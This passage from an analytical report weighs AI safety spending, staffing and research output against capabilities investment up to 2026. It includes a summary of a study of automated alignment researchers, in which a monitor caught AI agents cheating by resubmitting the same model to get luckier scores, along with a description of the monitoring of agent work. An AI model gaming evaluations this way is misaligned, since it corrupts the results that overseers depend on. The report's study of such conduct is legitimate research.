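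That estimate is now badly out of date, because Anthropic had 164 employees when he made it. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in revenue during the first nine months of 2026. Spending 1% of that on safety would come to $332 million, and spending 5% would come to about $1.7 billion, nearly as much as all 13 funders in Manifund's table expect to give in the whole year. An outsider can't tell which figure is closer to what Anthropic actually spends. Anthropic (2026) said the $65 billion it raised in May would go to safety research, computing power for customers, and new products, but it didn't say how much each would get.

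Even an accountant inside an AI company would struggle to produce a single figure for its safety spending. Studying whether a model deceives its operators is clearly safety research. It is less clear whether to count the work of stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, which the company would do even if nobody worried about extinction.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years, a commitment that outsiders might have been able to check.

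OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, though many people remembered the promise as a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by mid-2026. The announcement also left unclear whether the team would have that fifth for all four years or receive it in installments, perhaps 5% a year.

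Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike complained that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. By this account, anyone who counted the pledge as safety spending in 2023 would have overstated that spending, because the team never received most of what was promised.

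### What counts as spending on capabilities

Most ratios use capital expenditure (capex), the money companies spend on lasting assets, here mainly data centers and chips. Public companies have to report it, so the figures are reliable. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

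But a lot of this money has little to do with making AI more capable. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and data centers also store photographs and run ordinary business software. Even specialized AI chips can be used either to train a company's next model or to answer customers' questions with the current one, and answering questions takes up more chips as a service becomes popular. In its May statement, Anthropic described its new computing power as a way to meet growing demand for Claude.

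The capex figure also includes a chip's full cost in the year of purchase, even though the chip will work for several years. An accountant would spread the cost over the chip's useful life, which gives a lower yearly cost while spending is growing fast.

A decelerationist can fairly object to leaving customers out altogether, because customers' payments finance the next model and the hope of more customers is the main reason investors pay for research. The capex figure is also too low because it excludes researchers' salaries and covers only these four companies, though Oracle, xAI and the Chinese companies build data centers too.

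Investment in AI companies is another possible measure. Anthropic's share sale of November 2026 was the largest initial public offering ever, but news reports give different amounts for it. Moran reports 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion. About 956 million of those were new shares and the founders sold the rest, so Anthropic received roughly $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) adds $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for a total above $107 billion. The banks that ran the sale can buy another $12.2 billion of shares.

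None of these sums is spending, at least not yet. Anthropic will use the money over several years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts its commitments for computing power and data centers at some $900 billion, more than eight times what it raised. The company's value is even less suitable for comparison with safety spending. It rose from about $1.5 trillion at the offering price to about $2 trillion at the first trade, but that increase was not money spent on research.

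Capital spending and investment also overlap. When Google buys Anthropic shares, Anthropic can use the money to rent Google's data centers, and Google can use the rent to build more of them. A ratio that includes the investment, the rent and the construction in capabilities spending may count the same dollars three times.

The labs' research budgets would be the fairest comparison with safety grants because both pay for research, but the budgets are harder to find. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to serving customers. These budgets include whatever OpenAI spent on safety, so they overstate its spending on capabilities.

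### The ratio worked six ways

The table below compares safety and capabilities spending under different assumptions about each. The "one-fifth" rows assume that 20% of capex goes to capabilities research, the share that Dean and Larsen's example company keeps under a cap. The four companies don't publish the real share. The $4 billion figure for safety is the donors' total plus a guess of a little over $2 billion for government spending and the labs' internal safety work.

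| Money for capabilities | Money for safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capex, 2026: $725 billion | Coefficient's published grants, 2026: $287 million | 2,500 to 1 |
| Four companies' capex, 2025: $410 billion | 13 funders, 2025: $566 million | 720 to 1 |
| Four companies' capex, 2026: $725 billion | 13 funders, 2026: $1.85 billion | 390 to 1 |
| One-fifth of 2026 capex: $145 billion | 13 funders, 2026: $1.85 billion | 78 to 1 |
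| One-fifth of 2026 capex: $145 billion | Donors, governments and labs, 2026: $4 billion | 36 to 1 |
| OpenAI's research, first half of 2025: $6.7 billion | 13 funders, half of 2025: $283 million | 24 to 1 |

The highest ratio is about a hundred times the lowest. The highest is an overestimate because it relies on a single funder, Coefficient, whose database is incomplete. The lowest compares a single company with the donors to a whole field, so it is too low.

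Still, capabilities get more than 20 times as much money as safety in every row. To bring the fifth row down to 1 to 1, the labs would have to be spending over $140 billion a year on safety, more than four times what Anthropic took in from all its customers in nine months. Capabilities therefore get far more money than safety. How much more depends on what is counted, with a plausible range from a few dozen to several hundred times as much.

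Whether safety funding is catching up depends on whether one looks at the ratio or the dollar gap. Between 2025 and 2026, grants more than tripled while capex rose by 77%, so the ratio of capex to grants fell from 720 to 390. Over the same period, the dollar gap grew from about $409 billion to $723 billion.

### Where the popular ratios come from

Tristan Harris, who campaigns for safer technology, has popularized the claim that 2,000 times as much money goes to making AI more powerful as to making it controllable. He credits the figure to Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. People usually quote it without the two amounts behind it, so a listener can't tell whether it compares research with research or data centers with grants. It is close to the ratio in the first row of the table, which uses the least defensible choice of amounts to compare.

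Older comparisons often rely on Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. A ratio based on that estimate could be wrong by a factor of five even if the figure for capabilities spending is exact. The estimate is also six years old, and the safety field is much larger now.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), claims that safety gets less than a thousandth of the money it should. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The claim is based on a 2025 paper by Charles Jones, which estimates how much society ought to spend on reducing AI risk. The figure therefore compares actual safety spending with ideal safety spending, not with investment in capabilities.

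The post gives the ideal as 1% to 8% of American GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because if 1% is $290 billion, 8% is about $2.3 trillion. The estimate of a thousandfold shortfall is also out of date. A thousandth of $290 billion is $290 million, and the donors in Manifund's table expect to give more than six times that in 2026. The shortfall is now closer to 160-fold, measured against the lower end of the range.

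None of these ratios compares what accelerationists and decelerationists spend, because companies buy chips to make money and most safety grants pay for research. SFF is one of the funders closest to the decelerationists, since Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Dividing the four companies' capital spending by SFF's $64 million gives about 11,000 to 1. That is similar to the wiki's ratio, but it compares a single fund with spending on every new data center and many warehouses. Campaign money is a better guide to the contest between the camps, and both sides' amounts are in the millions.

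### How much would be enough?

The ratio of capabilities investment to safety spending doesn't show whether safety spending is adequate, because that depends on how hard alignment is. A ratio of 400 to 1 could be adequate if alignment turns out to be easy, and even 1 to 1 could be inadequate if alignment turns out to be impossible in the time available.

A company may spend billions training a frontier model, and safety researchers can then study it for the cost of their salaries and experiments, which will be much lower. A high ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending is therefore less alarming than it looks, provided companies give researchers proper access to their models.

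Extra money may also buy less and less. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the same organization, says that dozens of philanthropists want to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but have too few advisers who can find and check projects. It claims that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

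The organization is hiring, so it has a reason to describe its vacancies as important, but its giving is consistent with that claim. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Small projects, by contrast, seem to be short of money. Grantmaking.ai, a program run by Manifund, had $1 million to give away this year and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 got money. So a large donor may have trouble finding good ways to spend $100 million while dozens of people with promising ideas can't get $30,000. McAleese similarly thought in 2023 that the field was short of money, talent and leadership at once, and that each shortage made the others worse.

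Some spending serves both safety and capabilities, as the work on human ratings that helped make ChatGPT popular did. One commenter on McAleese's overview argued that some safety research, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), might increase the danger. Companies need some control over an AI before it becomes useful, so research that provides control can also speed up deployment. If that is right, moving a dollar from capabilities to safety would improve the ratio without making anyone safer. Most safety researchers would presumably say that an uncontrollable AI is worse, but the objection is a reason not to treat all safety spending as good and all capabilities spending as bad.

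*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) asks how much it would be worth paying to make a catastrophe less likely, and does not use spending ratios. Jones admits that the question first seemed to him "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics" (quoted in DT Next).

He starts with the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million, when they decide, for example, whether a road barrier is worth building. At that value, it should be worth spending up to 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to protect a person from a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the $100,000 over 20 years comes to $5,000 a year, or somewhat over 5% of GDP per person.

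The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. Spending that removes only half of it is worth at most $50,000. Jones therefore built a model in which both the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending can vary. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

Spending 1% of American GDP on AI safety for a year would cost about $290 billion, or roughly $850 for each of 340 million people. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is justified if it lowers everyone's chance of dying from AI by at least 0.0085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9915%. For anyone who thinks the risk is near 1%, it's hard to believe that $290 billion couldn't achieve such a small reduction. That is easier to believe for someone who puts the risk at one in a million, because there would be almost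 no risk to remove.

Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports how much the best level of safety spending changes with Jones's assumptions. In the main case, it is about four times the American defense budget. It is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half as large, 5.9% if safety measures remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if future generations are given weight. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as cautioning that he can't give the exact right number.

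The case for spending more on safety doesn't depend on counting future people, which matters because accelerationists often reject arguments that do. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, because these would kill so many people alive today.

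Jones's 1% would be hard to spend on research grants. If each new grantmaker can give out $30 million to $100 million a year, giving out $290 billion in a year would take about 2,900 to 9,700 of them. Manifund estimates that Coefficient, by far the largest funder, has 75 people working on AI.

Safety spending can also include lost economic output, as well as grants. Jones compares AI with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones notes that most of that cost was lost economic activity, which would not have appeared in a research budget. By the same accounting, slowing AI development for a year counts as safety spending, equal to the growth given up. A decelerationist could cite Jones in favor of a pause without asking for more grants. An accelerationist could accept the accounting but argue that a pause is one of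 the less effective ways to spend on safety.

### Donors who backed the labs

Some of the people who fund AI safety also helped to create the leading AI companies. In 2017, Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant averaged $10 million a year, more than the total of about $9 million that McAleese's sources give for all AI safety spending in 2017. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under the risks of advanced AI, so a tally based on the donor's own categories would include it as safety spending, even though it helped fund the lab that later released ChatGPT.

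Safety donors played an even larger part in funding Anthropic. Tallinn led its first investment round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic, the fourth funder in Manifund's table). The next year, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister company put about $500 million into Anthropic. McAleese estimates that Bankman-Fried's charitable FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, before FTX collapsed. Many people regarded Bankman-Fried's fortune as safety money, but it supplied about 15 times as much to a company building frontier models as to safety grants.

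The donors wanted a careful company among the leaders, where it could do safety research on the best models. It is hard to say whether that was worth the extra competition, but anyone comparing safety and capabilities spending has to classify the money. They could reasonably count it as safety spending because of the donors' intentions, or as capabilities spending because of what it bought. The two choices give very different totals for the years before 2023.

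Some of the wealth created by investment in AI capabilities is now starting to go to philanthropy. Anthropic's seven founders plan to donate 80% of their shares, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values at $112 billion. The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a public-benefit fund.

Stripe's Nan Ransohoff estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion. Berger rounded this to about $40 billion when he spoke to Smith, and that became the headline. The technology site TNW traced the figure to Ransohoff's essay and pointed out that Berger's organization expects to be among the largest recipients.

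Only part of that money would go to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation also wants to cure diseases, and many of Anthropic's staff may prefer to fund global health or animal welfare. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about $311 billion in assets would provide $6.84 billion a year for safety in the strict sense. That is nearly four times what donors expect to give in 2026. If capex stayed at this year's level, which few people expect, the ratio of capex to safety funding would fall to about 106 to 1.

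Nearly all of these future gifts depend on the price of AI shares. TNW argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. If investors lose faith in AI, funding for safety shrinks along with funding for capabilities. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep growing, donors can afford far more safety research because the labs have succeeded in selling powerful AI. Safety funding could then rise for years without any slowdown in AI development.

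It also creates a conflict for recipients, because a research group funded by Anthropic wealth may have to publish bad news about Anthropic. Funders have dealt with this in different ways. Manifund reports that Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient will invest in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its work on AI policy doesn't depend on the value of companies the policy might affect. That rule covers only Coefficient's own investments, so a future donor whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock could still have opinions about which projects deserve a grant.

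## Talent: counting and comparing the people

Donors to AI safety expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, but nobody can triple the number of experienced researchers in a year. Counting people may therefore be a better way to estimate how much research gets done than counting dollars.

### How the head counts work

The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to it. McAleese, who added up the safety grants for 2023, has also tried to count the people. He searched for organizations working on the safety of advanced AI and recorded when each one started. He used staff pages, LinkedIn and publications to guess how many people at each one worked on safety full-time, then fitted a curve to the yearly totals to find the growth rate.

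He separates technical work, such as testing models or studying what goes on inside them, from work on policy, governance and campaigning.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two totals | Yearly growth from his fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Both | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | Not given |

Technical work doubled in three years, which is an average growth of about 26% a year. The yearly rate is the cube root of the ratio of the later total to the earlier one, minus 1, and the cube root of 2 is about 1.26.

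The fitted curve for technical work gives a lower figure partly because McAleese assumed that every organization has always had as many safety staff as it has now. Google DeepMind has 30 in his 2025 data, so he also counts 30 in 2010, the year it started. The curve therefore reflects new organizations but not hiring at existing ones, which makes growth look too slow.

The two totals probably overstate growth, because his 2025 list adds some organizations that already existed in 2022. The effect is largest for non-technical work. One edition of the list has 489 non-technical FTEs, of whom 294 work at organizations that started in 2022 or earlier. Those 294 are nearly three times his 2022 total of 100, so either those organizations almost tripled their staff in three years or he missed many of them the first time. If those organizations didn't grow, non-technical work grew by about 18% a year.

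One reader noticed that McAleese consistently revises his counts for past years upward. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and in 2025 he put it above 100. The reader suggested that, if the pattern holds, the true current number is 50% to 100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers instead of 600. But the shortcut explains part of that revision, and it inflates only the counts for earlier years.

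His list also depends on who calls their work "AI safety". It leaves out a professor who studies how to stop language models from deceiving users but calls herself a language researcher. Readers thought he had missed a lot of academic work, along with Chinese institutes and university programs on "responsible AI". Company employees who divide their time between safety and ordinary product work are hard to count by any method.

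The list also overcounts some groups. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of them should count. Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

The careers organization 80,000 Hours used a similarly narrow definition in 2023. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* put the number working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It estimated that roughly 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but called that figure highly uncertain. The 400 agrees with McAleese's total for 2022, but the interval is so wide that this agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right.

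80,000 Hours now estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the large labs and in universities, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. This is much higher than McAleese's 1,100, but most of the difference probably comes from the wider definition. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* adds that not all of these people work on the danger of AI systems seeking power.

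Very few of the people in any of these counts campaign for a slowdown. In McAleese's non-technical list, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute together have about 45 FTEs. Some researchers elsewhere surely agree with them, and PauseAI also relies on volunteers. But most of the 1,100 people are employed to study AI or write policy about it, so the total is not a count of the decelerationists' workforce.

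### Safety staff at the large companies

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 for the other two companies.

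McAleese counts only 25 people at OpenAI, 15 in technical safety and 10 in governance. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain a jump from 25 to 200, so he and Olson must be counting different kinds of work. McAleese says he included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Mentat complains that Olson's category is undefined, and it may well include people who stop ChatGPT from giving criminals advice. Replacing McAleese's numbers for four companies with Olson's combined figure for them would raise his total from 1,100 to about 1,370.

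Olson's count implies 28 other employees for every safety employee, but many of the others sell subscriptions, draft contracts or run the payroll. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) compares her count with OpenAI's plan to have 8,000 employees by the end of the year. If the company hired no more safety staff, its 200 safety employees would be 2.5% of the total. This low share would be weak evidence about the balance of research if most of the new employees were salespeople.

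Nobody seems to have made a list of capabilities researchers as detailed as McAleese's list for safety. The nearest thing to a growth rate for the capabilities field comes from a commenter on his post, who suggested 30% to 40% a year. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers published each year doubles roughly every two years.

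These facts imply very different growth rates. Over four years, OpenAI's growth is 78% a year, a tripling is 32%, and the growth in papers is 41%. The company totals include lawyers, salespeople and safety teams, and the number of papers isn't the number of people. A young company can also grow faster than any whole field could. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* (2024) reports that Anthropic went from roughly 50 people in the summer of 2022 to around 500 two years later, more than tripling each year.

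So it isn't clear that capabilities staff are growing faster in percentage terms. The 35% figure is higher than McAleese's 21% for technical safety, and at those rates the ratio between the two fields would double in a little over six years. But it is lower than the 40% growth between his two totals. In absolute numbers the gap is almost certainly widening, because a field of 10,000 people that grows by 30% gains 3,000, while a field of 1,100 that grows by 40% gains 440.

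Even an exact count would not show how many people the problem needs. When a reader compared the safety field with the hundreds of thousands of people in green jobs in Britain, McAleese replied that the Apollo program took about 400,000 people, while one person discovered the law of gravitation.

### Pay, departures and transfers

Changes in where people work can reveal more about priorities than the size of a field does, because they show what companies will pay for and what employees will tolerate.

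In June 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few people in senior roles could expect offers close to that size. At the $600,000 a year that McAleese assumed for a safety researcher at Anthropic, $100 million would pay for about 167 of them for a year. Such offers mostly reflect how few people know how to train a frontier model and how much money a company hopes to make from one. But they also mean that a researcher who could do that work may give up a great deal of money by staying in safety.

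When a researcher moves from one company's safety team to another's, the total number of safety researchers in the industry stays the same. Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how a chatbot should respond to users in mental distress, then left for Anthropic's alignment team, as Field reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. Jan Leike had made the same move in 2024.

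A move like this could improve the company that loses the researcher. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. Amodei says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might praise a safety practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about why it is losing people.

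OpenAI has also broken up whole safety teams. When Leike resigned from the Superalignment team, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products", a statement that AI Democratic Governance's *Senior Safety Researchers Departing AI Labs* (2026) records. The company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) counts this as the second such closure in under two years and recommends judging companies by how long their safety teams last. (The count omits the AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI closed in October 2024.)

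The closure of a safety team is a useful warning sign but a poor measure of research effort. The company can move the team's members into product groups. They might have more influence there over what the company releases, or they might never finish another safety experiment, and the head count would be the same in both cases.

The same article describes two resignations from that February. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left with a warning that "the world is in peril". Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could be used to manipulate people. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Robert O'Callahan then resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make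 AI much faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz quotes his statement that "AI is already progressing too fast, so I had to quit".

Only O'Callahan's departure is a clear gain for decelerationists, because he worked on capabilities and left to avoid speeding them up. Hitzig objected to advertisements, which have little to do with the pace of development. Sharma was an experienced safety researcher at Anthropic, so his departure would count as a loss for safety in a head count, even if his warning changed some minds.

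Coxon was one employee among thousands, but Mowshowitz calls his resignation a tipping point in how seriously politicians took the danger. Public alarm about the attack on Hugging Face was already growing, so it's hard to separate its effect from that of the resignation. A resignation can influence politicians even though it barely changes the number of researchers, and Congress can easily miss a company hiring a hundred people. News reports also exaggerate how common protest is, because they rarely cover the employees who stay.

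Anthropic's transfers in 2026 involved many more people. In April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved some researchers from pretraining (a model's initial training) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

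The second round came with the November delay of Anthropic's next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Each transfer affects the comparison twice, because capabilities lose the same person that safety gains. The transfers are also large for this field, since McAleese listed only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025.

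But Amodei didn't break the number down, and much of the work is computer security. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Engineers who prevent model theft make a catastrophe less likely, but they also protect the company's lead, so an accelerationist who worries about China would also want to hire them. The April transfers were temporary, and these may be as well. If most of the 100 were still working on alignment a year from now, that would be better evidence of a lasting change.

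Moving engineers may not slow Anthropic down much. METR estimated that the company's pace had doubled in improving models' ability to do well-specified tasks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers credited much of the speed-up to help from AI.

### When AI agents do the research

A head count leaves out the research done by AI, which is a growing share. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using a scale devised by Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude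 led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic also reported about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, nearly three times the number of people Olson counted across four companies. But an agent might be rewriting a few lines of code while a person decides what the company should study next year, so a total that combined agents and employees would be meaningless.

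Computing power can at least be added up. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing for the AI-driven part of that work. Capabilities and other research therefore received about 16 times as much computing as safety overall, and about 7 times as much in the AI-driven part. These figures cover one week at a company that publicly emphasizes safety, so they probably overstate safety's share across the industry. But Anthropic points out that safety research can take a lot of human time without using much computing, in which case 6% would understate the effort.

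Anthropic made all of these measurements itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Another lab could get a quite different percentage from similar records.

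Even reliable figures for the agents' share of the work wouldn't show how much they speed up research. Anthropic has estimated that AI would have to boost its employees' productivity by roughly ten times as much as it does now to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. It also doubts that the employees are already four times as productive. This disagreement would have to be settled before 30,000 agents could be converted into an equivalent number of researchers.

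The best evidence on whether agents can replace safety researchers comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by members of Anthropic and its fellowship program. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten bad behaviors in small language models, one at a time, including deceiving users, flattering them and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each method for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results.

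The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed:

closed share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so if the result on any one test didn't improve, the method scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

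For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a person $150. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. (The $4 excludes the chips used for training and the time people spent building the tests.)

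Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The agents could see their scores and try again, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The people submitted an idea without seeing it tested. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, against an average of 20% for the human proposals. The summary also includes a much fairer comparison, in which the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

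The agents still relied heavily on earlier human research. Giving them a researcher's idea as a starting point didn't improve their results, but they had all read the published literature first, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery used the same published technique. They seem very good at refining known approaches, but a field also needs people to notice problems nobody has written about yet.

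A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. None of these became a winning method. Somebody has to design and check such monitors, so automation also creates some safety work. Across Anthropic, a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

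In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best method closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If a weaker model can do this for its successor, a small human team could direct far more alignment research than you would expect from its size. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, so the score is weaker evidence of how the improved model would behave elsewhere.

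Agents also do capabilities research, where progress is usually easier to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the most serious alignment failures may appear only when a model works for days on a difficult task, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Some failures have no test, so the agents have no score to improve. If automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, safety could fall further behind even while its head count grows faster.

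## Research output: counting safety papers

As AI agents do more of the work, a field's headcount becomes a worse guide to how much research gets done. Papers are another measure, and are easier to check because the big machine-learning conferences list everything they accept. The safety share, the fraction of published AI papers that count as safety research, has grown about 25-fold at the leading conferences since 2019.

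### Every paper at three conferences

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from 2026, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Its makers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted there from 2019 to 2026 and classify each as AI safety, reliability (including truthfulness and explaining a model's decisions), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. They limited AI safety to frontier risks and misaligned AI. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

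| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | All others | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, so its totals are too low. Its share of safety papers is probably about right, because that share is similar at all three conferences.

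Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers grew 111-fold, while the number of other papers grew about fourfold. There were 299 other papers for each safety paper in 2019 and 11 in 2026. But the gap between the two totals widened from 2,683 papers to 9,981, because the conferences accepted 9,278 more papers in 2026 than in 2019 and only 990 of the additional papers were about safety. As long as the conferences keep growing, the gap will shrink only if safety papers make up more than half of the increase.

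As with money, safety's share of papers is growing, but the absolute gap is widening. The share is the better measure of how researchers divide their attention. The absolute gap is hard to interpret because safety research doesn't require one paper for every paper on making chatbots cheaper to run, and "all others" includes work on fairness and reliability.

The 111-fold figure is fragile because it depends on a count of only nine safety papers in 2019. If the language model overlooked another nine that year, the true growth was half as large. If it misclassified one in 300 of the other papers as safety papers, it would have found nine even if there were none. The count grew tenfold in the three years from 2023, when there were 101 safety papers, and this smaller figure is much more reliable.

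Because the count relies only on titles and abstracts, it also depends on which terms are in fashion. Someone who studies how to fool image classifiers has more reason to mention AI safety in an abstract today than in 2019. Some of the rise may therefore be old research under a new name. Relabeling probably doesn't explain most of it, since the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT and the open letters had drawn wide attention to the subject.

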